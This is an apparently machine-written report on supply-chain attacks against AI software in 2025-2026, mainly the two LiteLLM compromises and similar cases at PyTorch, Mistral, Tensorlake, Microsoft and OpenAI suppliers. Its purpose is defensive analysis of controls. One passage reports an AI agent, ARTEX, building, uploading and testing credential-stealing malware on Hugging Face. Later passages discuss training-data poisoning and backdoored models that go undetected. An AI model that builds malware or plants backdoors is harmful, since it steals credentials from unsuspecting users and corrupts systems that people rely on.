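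Users normally do that checking on their own computers, so a registry cannot easily measure it. Kliukovkin found that the check is still mostly manual for models, so the accounting team would have to add it to its own pipeline and make the pipeline stop when the check fails.

### Permissions, pinned actions and leaked secrets

Pipelines often have more access than they need. In *Characterizing the Security of GitHub CI Workflows* (2022), Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues examined 447,238 workflows in 213,854 GitHub repositories. They found that 99.8% had write access to the repository, although read-only access would have been safer. The main reason was GitHub's default at the time, which gave a workflow write access unless its author restricted it. GitHub made read-only access the default for new repositories in February 2023, but existing ones kept their settings.

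The 2022 figure is therefore too high for projects started since then, but the problem persists. Moazen and colleagues later found that most steps with write access in the projects they tested did not need it.

Few projects pin their build actions to a fixed commit. In 2024 the security company Legit Security reported that about 98% of references to actions in public GitHub workflows were unpinned. Most workflows instead named a version tag, which can be moved to a different commit. Some of those references are to GitHub's own actions, where a takeover is less likely. But one unpinned action from a small publisher is enough to let malicious code into a job that holds a publishing token.

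In November 2025 the cloud security company Wiz searched GitHub for secrets belonging to the 50 companies on Forbes's list of leading private AI firms, and found verified leaks at 65% of them. Besides the companies' current files, Wiz searched deleted copies of repositories and the personal repositories of people who worked there. A password deleted from a file may remain in the repository's history, so the company also has to cancel the password. Wiz, which sells security products, could search only public material, so its figure does not include secrets in private repositories or build systems.

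Build systems may be the more important place to look. NHIMG, which runs courses on securing machine credentials, cites a claim in *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* that 59% of the machines compromised in one major 2025 supply-chain attack were CI/CD machines rather than personal computers.

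## The two LiteLLM compromises of 2026

LiteLLM is a *gateway*, a program that passes requests from an organisation's applications to the companies that provide its AI models. If the accounting team used several paid models, its gateway would hold the keys to all of them, and malware on that server could steal every key at once. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports 92 million monthly downloads of LiteLLM from PyPI and lists NVIDIA, Netflix and AT&T among its users.

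Attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026. The project then rebuilt its release process around trusted publishing, signed images and stricter approval. In October, an attacker published another malicious version.

### March: a scanner steals the publishing token

The first attack began with Trivy, an open-source scanner that LiteLLM's pipeline used to find known vulnerabilities. On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub build action. A project that requested the action by one of those tags received the malicious version without changing its own settings.

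HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says that LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy without pinning it. The scanner did not need the token for publishing to PyPI, but the token was in the same build environment, so the malicious version of Trivy could read it and send it to TeamPCP. HackerNoon places the theft in GitHub Actions, while BoostSecurity links it to LiteLLM's pipeline on CircleCI. LiteLLM used both services, and the same mistake would have exposed the token on either.

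On 24 March TeamPCP used the token to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's pipeline. The malware in 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded the gateway's server code. Version 1.82.8 added a *startup file*, which Python runs whenever it starts. On a machine with that version installed, any Python program could set off the malware, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

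The startup file also led to the attack's discovery. The malware launched a new Python process, which ran the startup file and launched another, and so on. Without this mistake, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts how Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, traced the problem after his computer ran out of memory.

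### How long the March packages were available

Reports of the exposure range from 40 minutes to more than five hours, mostly because they measure different things.

| Period on 24 March (UTC) | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 10:39 to about 11:25 | How long PyPI offered the malicious versions |
| 10:39 to 16:00 | When an installation could have been affected, according to LiteLLM |
| 08:00 to 12:44 | Which build jobs a volunteer's search script examines by default |

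LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the first period as about 40 minutes and also contains the two longer periods. HackerNoon gives the first as about 45 minutes. The search script's period starts more than two hours before the packages existed, so it is clearly a safety margin. The 16:00 limit is probably one too, although an installation after 11:25 could still have been harmful if it used a copy from a company's cache or internal mirror. LiteLLM's figure and HackerNoon's timeline both contradict some early accounts, which said that PyPI offered the packages for two to three hours.

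### How many organisations the March attack exposed

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data. Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the archive contained 433,909 files, and that Hudson Rock traced 118,829 sets of data from build machines to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK, another security company, estimated from a separate dataset of about 434,000 stolen files that the attack had exposed close to 2,500 organisations.

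The two companies' file counts are nearly identical, which suggests that they had much the same data and that their estimates are not fully independent. A count of domains is also not an exact count of organisations, because one company may own several domains and many files contained passwords with nothing to show whose they were. CloudSEK stressed that it had counted exposed organisations and had not confirmed that anybody broke into them.

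It is harder to tell how much of the archive came from LiteLLM. Alon Gal, Hudson Rock's co-founder, attributed all of it to the 40 minutes when the malicious packages were available. But Trivy had been compromised for five days by then, and its malicious version also stole secrets from build machines. If most of the files came from Trivy, most of the organisations were exposed before the LiteLLM packages appeared, as some have claimed.

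A rough calculation makes this claim plausible. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* puts LiteLLM's downloads at more than 95 million a month, or about 2,200 a minute. In 40 minutes that makes

2,200 × 40 = 88,000 downloads

of all versions, including old and harmless ones. The archive holds about five files for each of these downloads. LiteLLM could still be the main source, since version 1.82.8 could run many times on one machine, but it is easier to account for so many files if Trivy supplied a large share. Only the date and origin of each file could settle the matter. Until somebody publishes those, 2,500 is best read as an estimate for the whole campaign.

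### What LiteLLM repaired

LiteLLM stopped publishing releases and brought in Google's Mandiant team to investigate. LiteLLM's *security townhall updates* says that within three days the project had replaced its PyPI, GitHub and Docker credentials, deleted about 6,000 old branches and pinned all its GitHub build actions. It was still pinning the tools it ran on CircleCI. It also compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with the source code on GitHub, and published digests of the ones it found clean.

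On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline. By October, according to LiteLLM and IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the release process had these protections:

- *Isolated environments* kept the parts of the pipeline apart, so that a tool like Trivy would not run next to publishing secrets.
- *A private repository* handled releases separately from the public code.
- *Trusted publishing* replaced the stored PyPI token that TeamPCP had stolen.
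- *Immutable image tags* stopped anyone from replacing a published container image under the same version number.
- *Signed images* carried a signature that the pipeline made with a stored key.
- *A device-locked account*, which worked only from one laptop in LiteLLM's office, had to approve each release.

LiteLLM's image tags were immutable except for "latest" and "main-stable", which its release notes describe as rolling tags that moved to each new stable image. The project also planned to add SLSA build provenance.

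LiteLLM also hired the security company Veria Labs to audit the gateway's code, started paying people who reported vulnerabilities, and appointed a director of security. Before October it announced an updated SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls operated over several months. Such a report would reassure many customers, but an auditor usually tests a sample of controls and could easily miss a single unrevoked key.

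### October: from an old key to a signed release

On 21 October LiteLLM's pipeline published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The project first explained, the same day, that the attacker had probably found GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal LiteLLM server. Its engineers had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, include a user's token in data that LiteLLM might log. Help Net Security and IT-Administrator both reported this theory.

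Two days later LiteLLM published a fuller analysis, and it now says that parts of the earlier account were inaccurate or incomplete. Claude Code may well have put tokens in logs, but the analysis traces the stolen tokens to a different source. As The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) relays it, the attack went as follows:

1. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM uploaded a settings file to a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, a system for running coding agents. The team noticed, removed the file from the repository's visible history and listed the exposed keys for revocation. It never revoked the master key.
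2. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the Agent Platform and took a GitHub token from it. The platform used the token to let agents propose code changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full permissions.
3. That evening the attacker added code to temporary branches and ran workflows that sent out the tokens of two engineers. The attacker deleted the records of these runs a few minutes later.
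4. On 21 October, between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC, the attacker overrode the branch protection and changed the release pipeline. It now took its source code from *Berri-AI/litellm*, a lookalike of the real repository, *BerriAI/litellm*.
5. The attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.
6. The pipeline published the Python package at 11:39 and the container images at 11:46. By 11:54 the attacker had deleted the records of the release.

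The master key had been public for 136 days before the attacker used it. Revoking it during that time would have closed this route. Hiding the file was not enough, because anyone could have copied the key while it was visible.

A narrower token would have limited the damage even with the master key still valid. An agent that proposes changes needs permission to create a branch and open a proposal, but not to override branch protection or change the release pipeline. The owner's token gave an experimental agent system direct access to every repository in the organisation. Deleting 6,000 old branches in March did not help, because the attacker created new ones.

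LiteLLM normally required the device-locked account to approve each release. Only days earlier, it had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release so that it could publish bug fixes more often. The attacker controlled three engineers' accounts, and the pipeline could not detect that the same person was using them.

The stricter rule would have required access to the laptop, which the attacker is not known to have had. However, somebody with an owner's permissions can usually change the rules for approving a release, so the stricter rule might have added a step without stopping the release.

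According to LiteLLM's later analysis, the owner's token let the attacker override the branch protection and also led to the other two tokens. The controls were therefore less independent than LiteLLM suggested on the day of the attack, when it said the attacker had needed to defeat "multiple independent security controls". A control adds little protection against an attacker who can already switch it off.

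### What the malicious release did

TecnoAndroid reports that the attacker added startup files to LiteLLM's installation package and left the application code unchanged. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also traces the credential theft to Python's startup mechanism. As with version 1.82.8 in March, the malware ran whenever Python started. It looked for cloud keys, browser passwords and the login files of coding agents such as Codex and Claude. It also tried to read the table where a LiteLLM gateway stores its customers' model keys.

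Checking for the malware with pip, the usual tool for listing installed packages, could trigger it because pip is a Python program. IT-Administrator reports that LiteLLM advises deleting the malicious files before running pip, and preferably rebuilding the whole environment.

According to Help Net Security, the security company Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines. The attacker was checking whether the keys gave access to AI models, which a thief can use or resell at the victim's expense. A team that heard of the attack that afternoon therefore had very little time to replace its keys.

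The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) gives Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads from PyPI. It also cites a report that the attack is believed to have hit tens of thousands of users, but the download count can't establish that. One organisation's pipeline may download a package hundreds of times a day, and mirrors and security scanners download every new release automatically. But the figure also leaves out anyone who received the malware in a container image.

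### Whether a check on the source would have worked

The container images had valid signatures because LiteLLM's own pipeline had signed them. But their build records gave the source as *Berri-AI/litellm*, according to the security company Socket (reported by Help Net Security). A verification policy that required the source to be exactly *BerriAI/litellm* would have rejected the images.

This check would have worked partly because of the attacker's choices. Someone who controls a release workflow may also control the source name it writes into its records, so the attacker could perhaps have written the real one. With the owner's permissions, the attacker could also have added the malware to the real repository and built from there. The build record would then have been accurate and the release would have passed the source check, although anyone who read the public code could have seen the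 malicious change.

The answer is less certain for the Python package, because it is not known whether version 1.107.0 had a PyPI attestation or what such an attestation recorded. When a project uses trusted publishing, an attestation identifies the repository whose workflow publishes the package. LiteLLM published from its private release repository, using a workflow that downloaded the code from elsewhere. An attestation for 1.107.0 would therefore probably have named the genuine release repository, and a customer who expected that name would have accepted the package.

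A stricter customer might have accepted only releases from the public repository, *BerriAI/litellm*. But if legitimate releases also came from the private repository, this rule would have rejected them, and the customer would soon have dropped it. To catch the substitution, an attestation would have to record separately which repository supplied the code and which one ran the workflow, and something the attacker did not control would have to fill in both.

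The March packages never went through the pipeline, so a customer who required provenance from it would have rejected them. Requiring provenance was probably not practical at the time, because LiteLLM was still publishing with a stored token and its ordinary releases are unlikely to have had any provenance to check.

Comparing the package's contents with the public source code would have exposed both attacks. ITPro reports that researchers at Endor Labs found the malicious code in the March versions was missing from GitHub, and The Decoder notes that GitHub had no matching releases. In October, the official source for 1.107.0 was clean, according to IT-Administrator, so a comparison would have shown that the startup files had been added. This takes more work than checking a signature, because LiteLLM distributed seven builds of version 1.107.0 for different systems, and a package may legitimately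 contain compiled files that are not in the source. Still, a new file that runs every time Python starts should be rare enough to justify a closer look.

### Who escaped and how fast outsiders noticed

Users who had pinned an earlier version escaped both attacks if they did not update while the malicious versions were available. In March this included everyone who used LiteLLM's official container image, because the project built the image from pinned packages. In October, however, the pipeline itself produced malicious images, and anyone who requested "latest", "main-latest" or "main-stable" during the attack got the malware. Users who had pinned the digest of version 1.106.2 did not.

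Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise registry were also unaffected by the October compromise. This may be because a separate process supplied that registry, or because no enterprise release happened to be due that morning. Only the first explanation would be a good argument for separate distribution.

Outsiders noticed the October attack far sooner than LiteLLM could have been expected to, with the release records deleted. TecnoAndroid says that several security companies spotted the malicious package within six minutes of its publication. Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported it at 12:06, about 26 minutes after publication. Removing it took longer:

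| Place | Malicious version available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:39 to 13:23 | 104 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:46 to 13:51 | 125 minutes |
| Docker Hub | 11:46 to 14:20 | 154 minutes |

PyPI therefore offered the package for 77 minutes after Machluf's report. If the 49,000 downloads were spread evenly over the 104 minutes, about 36,000 came after the report. In March, a chance discovery led to removal within about 45 minutes. Faster detection did not shorten the exposure in October because the registries took longer to act.

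Waiting even one day before installing a new release would have protected users from both attacks. In the October case, security companies found the malware by examining new releases, which weakens the complaint that people who wait depend on others getting hacked first.

### The controls compared

In the table below, "would have worked" describes a check that would have revealed the attack to any user who made it.

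| Control | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned build tools | Absent for Trivy | Present, but the attacker used another route |
| Isolated release environment | Absent | Present but bypassed |
| Trusted publishing | Absent | Present but bypassed |
| Narrow GitHub tokens | Not involved | Absent for the Agent Platform |
| Revocation of exposed keys | Unclear | Absent for the master key |
| Branch protection | Not involved | Present but bypassed |
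| Approval of releases | No effect on a direct upload | Relaxed that week, then bypassed |
| Signed container images | Absent, but the images were clean | Present but bypassed |
| Immutable version tags | Not involved | Present, but "latest" could still move |
| Check of the container's recorded source | Not involved | Would have worked |
| Comparison of the package with the public source | Would have worked | Would have worked |
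| Versions pinned by users | Effective | Effective |
| Private enterprise registry | Not reported | Effective, for uncertain reasons |

The repairs seem to have closed the route TeamPCP had used, although the October column may suggest that they achieved little. In March a single stolen token was enough to publish malware from any computer, whereas in October the attacker had to take over a GitHub organisation, alter its pipeline and obtain an approval, which left far more traces. The attacker could do this because the repairs concentrated on the release process, while an agent system outside it held a token that controlled that process.

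One project is not enough evidence even for this reading. Nobody knows how many attempts the new controls blocked between March and October, because a failed attack often leaves no public record. The table would look the same if they had stopped ten attackers and missed one, which would make them very useful. The two attacks may also have had little in common. TeamPCP was working through a series of popular tools, whereas LiteLLM has not identified the October attacker, who waited more than ten days between stealing the tokens and using them. Some of the difference in method may come from the attackers' preferences rather than the repairs.

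LiteLLM is also an unusual target. It holds valuable keys and has a very large number of users, so attackers will put more effort into it than into a typical package. More security companies watch it too. All the registries had stopped offering 1.107.0 within about two and a half hours, whereas malware in an obscure package might last for weeks. Most of what is known about the October attack comes from LiteLLM, which got the cause wrong at first and was missing logs that the attacker had deleted. LiteLLM says it is now confident of the sequence of events. Outsiders can check the public parts, such as the release times and the lookalike name, but they have to rely on LiteLLM's account of what happened inside the Agent Platform.

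### Changes since October

LiteLLM said in its analysis that it was revoking all its tokens for internal systems and outside services. This is a sensible response to an attack that one forgotten key made possible, but it is a one-time fix. The project will expose another key sooner or later, and its safety will then depend on whether somebody confirms that the exposed key no longer works.

On 23 October the project also replaced the key it used to sign container images. A user who had saved the old public key would have seen every new image fail the signature check and would have had to decide whether the new key was genuine, which was not easy just after an attacker had controlled the owner's account. GitHub did not show the commit that introduced the new key as verified until about 30 October, when LiteLLM also published the key's fingerprint, a short value that users can compare with their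 own copy.

LiteLLM has used Sigstore's keyless method instead since 15 November, starting with a test release of version 1.111.0. The change would not have prevented the October release, because the attacker ran the real pipeline, but it would have helped the investigation. The attacker could not have deleted the entries in Sigstore's public log along with the other records.

The project has also announced a private registry for urgent security fixes, to give organisations time to install a fix before it becomes public. Attackers can now use AI agents to study a public fix and work out how to exploit the flaw. The registry is not designed to prevent tampering. If the same pipeline supplies both the public and private registries, an attacker who takes it over could put malware in both, and private customers would receive it as an urgent update.

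## Other compromises of AI tools, model repositories and suppliers

Attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, publishing malware with a stolen token in March and through the project's own pipeline in October. Other attackers used both routes against AI packages that year. Some compromises began on a model-sharing site or at a company that supplied an AI developer.

### Uploads from outside the project

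In December 2022, an attacker targeted users of PyTorch's *nightly* test versions without a stolen token or access to the pipeline. PyTorch offered these versions through its own registry, along with a dependency called torchtriton, and the attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. The installer checked both registries and used the PyPI copy, so people who installed a nightly version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got malware that collected their files and server login keys. PyTorch's developers then renamed the dependency and reserved the new name on PyPI. Pinning torchtriton by digest or installing every package from an internal mirror would have prevented the substitution.

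More often, attackers steal a project's upload token. On 19 May 2026, an attacker used one to publish three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft toolkit for long-running programs. SafeDep's *Malicious durabletask on PyPI* found no matching changes in the GitHub repository and no run of the publishing workflow that day. In a similar attack on pantheon-agents, a thief used a long-lived PyPI token and did not change the source code, according to an advisory carried by the security company Averlon. Trusted publishing would have helped both projects if they had also revoked their old tokens.

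A week before the durabletask attack, a *worm*, or self-spreading malware, reached the French AI developer Mistral. It spread by publishing infected versions of its victims' packages, including Mistral's software development kit (SDK), which customers' programs use to call the company's models. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) links the malicious releases to one developer's infected device and reports that the company's own infrastructure was unaffected.

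The worm published malicious versions of the SDK on npm, the main JavaScript registry, and on PyPI. The npm versions appeared at 22:45 UTC on 11 May, according to GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), an entry in a vulnerability database, and the PyPI version followed soon after midnight. Each was available for two to four hours. The npm versions did no harm because their startup script referred to a file that didn't exist. The PyPI version, 2.4.6, stole credentials on Linux machines as soon as a program loaded the SDK. According to LiteLLM, it also had a one-in-six chance of trying to delete every file on machines in certain regions.

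GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mistralai package* (2026) notes that Mistral's public repository contained no version 2.4.6 and no record of its release, so anyone who compared the package with the source code would have become suspicious. LiteLLM avoided the malware because it sends requests directly to Mistral's service over the web and never installs the SDK. The accounting team could do the same for a service that it uses in only one or two ways, although it would have to maintain the code for those requests itself.

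### Releases from the project's own pipeline

In December 2024 an attacker inserted malicious code into the pipeline of Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. The attacker exploited a badly configured workflow that handled changes proposed by outsiders, and planted files in a cache. The pipeline then published two malicious versions through the project's trusted publisher. Both mined cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Users noticed that the package on PyPI contained code that was not on GitHub, and the first malicious version was removed after about 12 hours. Two days later the attacker published two more versions with an old PyPI token that the project had not revoked.

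TanStack made a very similar mistake 17 months later, and the worm that reached Mistral spread from TanStack. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* says that every earlier wave of the worm began with a stolen credential. This time, the attackers' files sat in TanStack's cache for eight hours until a maintainer accepted an ordinary change, which started a release.

*Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (The Hacker News, 2026) quotes a StepSecurity researcher as saying that the malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance at SLSA Build level 3. That level is questionable, because files from one workflow ended up in another workflow's release, which level 3 is supposed to prevent. But a customer could not have known this from the provenance, which correctly named the build service, the repository and the workflow, so a policy like the one for the accounting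 team's container would have accepted the packages.

Tensorlake is a cloud service that runs AI agents, and the code they write, in isolated environments. At 01:20 UTC on 7 October 2026, somebody using a maintainer's name began adding malicious files to the public repository for its JavaScript package. A day later the project's release workflow published them as version 0.5.144, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

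Researchers detected the malicious package about 11 minutes after publication, says Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by a law firm. It gives average downloads as 12,000 a week, or about 1.2 a minute, so roughly

1.2 × 11 ≈ 13 downloads

would have taken place before detection, plus any before npm removed the package. The source code had been malicious for much longer. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) appeared at 02:54 UTC on 8 October, more than 25 hours after the first malicious change. Security companies examine new npm releases automatically, but apparently nobody was watching this repository as closely.

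Comparing the package with its source would not have exposed this attack, because both contained the malware. Accurate provenance would not have helped either. Requiring two people to approve every change could have stopped it, unless the attacker had enough access to override that requirement, as LiteLLM's attacker did in October. Tensorlake's isolated environments gave no protection because the malware ran when a developer installed the package, before any agent started.

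The Tensorlake malware was also hard to remove. It added settings files to the victim's projects so that it would run again when somebody opened a project in Claude Code or the editor VS Code. A separate program kept checking whether a stolen GitHub token still worked. If the victim revoked the token, this program could delete the contents of the victim's home directory. Mishcon de Reya therefore advises removing the program before revoking credentials. The attacker can keep using the token until it is revoked, so the victim has to work quickly.

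### Microsoft's agent-framework

On 17 November 2026 an attacker published a malicious version (1.26.1) of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI. Its malware ran whenever Python started. The release still used the toolkit's genuine core, so customers' agents kept working.

Help Net Security reports that StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket caught the malicious versions. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that PyPI quarantined 1.26.1 after 31 minutes, but the attacker uploaded 1.26.2 two minutes later, and that version lasted about eight minutes. Version 1.26.2 restored one of Microsoft's original files and also requested tokens from GitHub. Its malicious code was in files with new names, so a filter that looked for the first version's file names would have missed it.

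PyPI could perhaps have prevented the second release by freezing the whole project. According to LiteLLM, it had quarantined the entire Mistral SDK project in May. A freeze also prevents people from installing clean versions, so a registry might hesitate to freeze a package with nearly 200,000 downloads a month. But an attacker who has published one malicious version can probably publish another until somebody finds out how they got in. Stopping new installations for half an hour seems justified to prevent that.

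TechRadar estimates about 150 downloads of the malicious versions, based on an average of 287 an hour. This covers only the 31 minutes before the first quarantine. For both versions, the same method gives

287 × 39/60 ≈ 187 downloads

Either figure could be too high because the hourly average includes people who request older versions, and, as with LiteLLM, neither is a count of victims.

It is still unclear how the attacker got permission to publish. According to Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026), investigators suspect that somebody gained access to an account with publishing rights. If the cause was another stored token, Microsoft had had six months since the durabletask attack to remove it, but no published evidence connects the two attacks. Microsoft made some of its repositories private while it investigated. At the end of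 November it could not say when it would reopen the toolkit's source code, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*. While the code was private, outsiders could not easily check a release against it.

### Malicious models from an AI agent

On 24 November 2026 a new Hugging Face account published what it described as a fine-tuned Llama model. The files contained a program for stealing credentials but no real weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises a report by JFrog. JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested the malware. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

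JFrog could trace the malware because the agent ran it on its own machine as a test, 14 seconds after the upload. The malware posted the agent's API key, database password and list of tasks to Hugging Face. Five hours later the same account, now renamed, published another model. This one had no weight files for a pickle scanner to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the malware had reached anybody else.

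Several existing safeguards worked. The first model hid code in pickle files and in its chat template. PyTorch's default loader would have blocked the pickle files, and the Transformers library would have blocked the template, but some servers process templates without this protection and were still at risk. Both models included custom Python code that ran only if the user had turned on the *trust_remote_code* setting. The second model relied on this code alone, so it could compromise only users who had turned the setting on.

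The malware sent the stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face. An outbound allowlist would often have let it through, because servers that download models from Hugging Face must be able to reach the site. Seven months earlier, *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had described criminals storing stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets. ThreatRoundup recommends letting such servers download from the site but blocking their uploads. The accounting team could do this easily, because its servers don't need to publish models there.

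Hugging Face suffered an intrusion in July 2026 and said afterwards that it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets (Axios, *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, 2026). The company did not explain how it had checked.

### Breaches at suppliers

Until November 2025, OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to study how developers used the website for its API. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), an attacker sent deceptive text messages, broke into some of Mixpanel's systems and exported customer data. The data included names, email addresses, user IDs, approximate locations and browser details, according to CyberInsider. OpenAI said the attacker did not get conversations, passwords, API keys or payment details.

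Mixpanel discovered the breach on 8 or 9 November but did not give OpenAI the affected data until 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day. Its first statement, which OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* reproduces, said that ChatGPT users were unaffected. OpenAI later corrected this, saying that the breach had affected a limited number of them, who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the API website.

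Mixpanel apparently had no credentials for OpenAI's systems, so the breach could not spread there. But Mixpanel held more personal data than its job seems to have required. An analytics service can usually count visits using a random number for each user, and OpenAI could have kept the list matching numbers to names. The thief would then have learned much less about whom to target with convincing phishing messages, which could expose the API keys in developers' accounts.

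OpenAI also probably had no contract with TanStack, the supplier whose packages infected two of its employees' devices with malware in May 2026. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the company found no evidence that anybody had accessed user data, compromised its production systems or altered its software. The attackers got limited access to its internal code repositories and took a small amount of credential material, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to TanStack supply chain cyber attack*.

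VPN Central's *OpenAI says two employee devices were hit* reports that the affected repositories included signing material for OpenAI's products. A thief with a working signing key could have made a fake ChatGPT app that a Mac would accept as OpenAI's own. OpenAI replaced its certificates, gave Mac users until 12 June to update their apps, and worked with platform providers to prevent new approvals under the old certificates. It found no sign that anyone had misused the stolen credentials. If the keys had been kept on hardware devices that never release them, the malware could not have copied them from a repository, and users would not have had to update.

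### What the package attacks have in common

The table compares the five main package cases. The last column shows whether comparing the package with its genuine source would have revealed the malware.

| Package | How the attacker published | Time available | What the malware took | Comparison with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch nightly's torchtriton | Used the same name on PyPI | About 5 days | Login keys and other files | Would have worked |
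| Ultralytics | Project's pipeline, then an old token | About 12 hours for the first of four versions | Computing power | Would have worked |
| Mistral SDK (PyPI) | Infected developer device | 2 to 4 hours | Credentials | Would have worked |
| Tensorlake | Malicious change to the real source | At least 11 minutes | Credentials | Would have failed |
| agent-framework | Unexplained | 39 minutes across two versions | Credentials | Unclear |

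Waiting one day before installing new releases would have protected users in every case except PyTorch's. A week's wait would have been impractical for PyTorch's nightly versions, which people install to get the latest changes.

Five cases are too few to establish a trend towards faster detection, although detection time seems to have fallen from days in 2022 to minutes in late 2026, and security companies now scan new packages as they appear. The recent cases are also biased towards fast discoveries, because a malicious package published in October 2026 that stays hidden for a year will not be in any table until October 2027.

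Credentials were the main target in most of these attacks, as in both LiteLLM compromises. The worm that reached Mistral and Tensorlake used stolen publishing tokens to spread automatically. Because credentials stolen in one attack are often used to start another, short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens protect other people as well as their owner.

### Altered models and missing reports

No affected company has confirmed that any of these attacks changed the weights or training data of a production model. There have been related incidents elsewhere. In 2018 Google reported that spammers had made several large-scale attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter by marking their own messages as legitimate. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that an intern had deliberately interfered with the training of a research model, but that this had not affected its commercial products.

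In May 2025 xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of its Grok chatbot on X. The change led Grok to raise a particular political subject in unrelated conversations, without altering its weights or training data. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange. If the change had been a backdoor with a rare trigger, they would have seen nothing unusual until the trigger appeared.

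The shortage of confirmed cases has two plausible explanations. Attackers may seldom alter models, because doing so is slower than stealing a key and the reward is less certain, or they may do so undetected. Credential theft usually leaves evidence, because the malware contacts an outside server and the stolen keys later turn up in use, but adding a few poisoned examples to training data leaves neither of these signs.

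Suppose that attackers carry out 20 credential thefts and 5 model alterations in a year, and that investigators discover 80% of the thefts but only 2% of the alterations. The public would hear of about 16 thefts. The chance that it would hear of no alterations at all is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

or 90%, even though a fifth of the attacks were alterations. With the same 2% chance of discovery, as many as 148 alterations could take place and still leave at least a 5% chance of no reports. These rates are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. But unless the chance of discovery is fairly high, a lack of reports says little about how often attackers alter models.

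Incentives probably widen the gap. Security companies win customers by being first to report a malicious public package, but they cannot examine a private training set. Many countries require companies to tell people about stolen personal data, but a developer who finds 300 suspicious training examples may simply delete them and retrain, without establishing whether somebody planted them.

Statements from victims need careful reading for the same reason. Sharma, founder of the consultancy Move78 International, argues from the OpenAI case that a supplier's public statement matters but is limited evidence for its customers. When a company says it found no evidence of tampering, the value of that statement depends on what the company could check. OpenAI was able to compare its published apps with clean builds. To check training data in this way, a developer would need digests recorded before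 the intrusion and stored where the intruder could not change them. Without those digests, even an honest investigation might find no evidence of tampering because it had nothing to compare the data with.

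## What practitioners report and what authorities require

Researchers have asked security staff why the available controls often go unused, and governments have begun to recommend or require some of them.

### Signatures that nobody checks

Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 security practitioners from 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*. They invited 30 people, starting with the organising committee of KubeCon, a cloud software conference, and then following up contacts and recommendations. Members of the research team who had ties to that committee or to a popular signing tool took no part in the analysis.

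Nearly everyone signed software, and few checked signatures:

| Activity | Practitioners (of 18) |
|---|---|
| Sign the final product | 18 |
| Sign the output of the build | 14 |
| Check signatures on source code before the build | 4 |
| Check signatures on outside packages | 3 |
| Check the build's signature before deployment | 2 |

One interviewee said, "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Another, whose company signs its container images, knew of no customer who verified them.

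The obstacle named most often was key management, which ten of the 18 interviewees mentioned. Six mentioned compatibility with other tools, and five a lack of expertise. Four said organisations use signing mainly to tick a box. Four interviewees had been through an attack, and all their teams fixed the immediate problem, but none changed how it used signatures.

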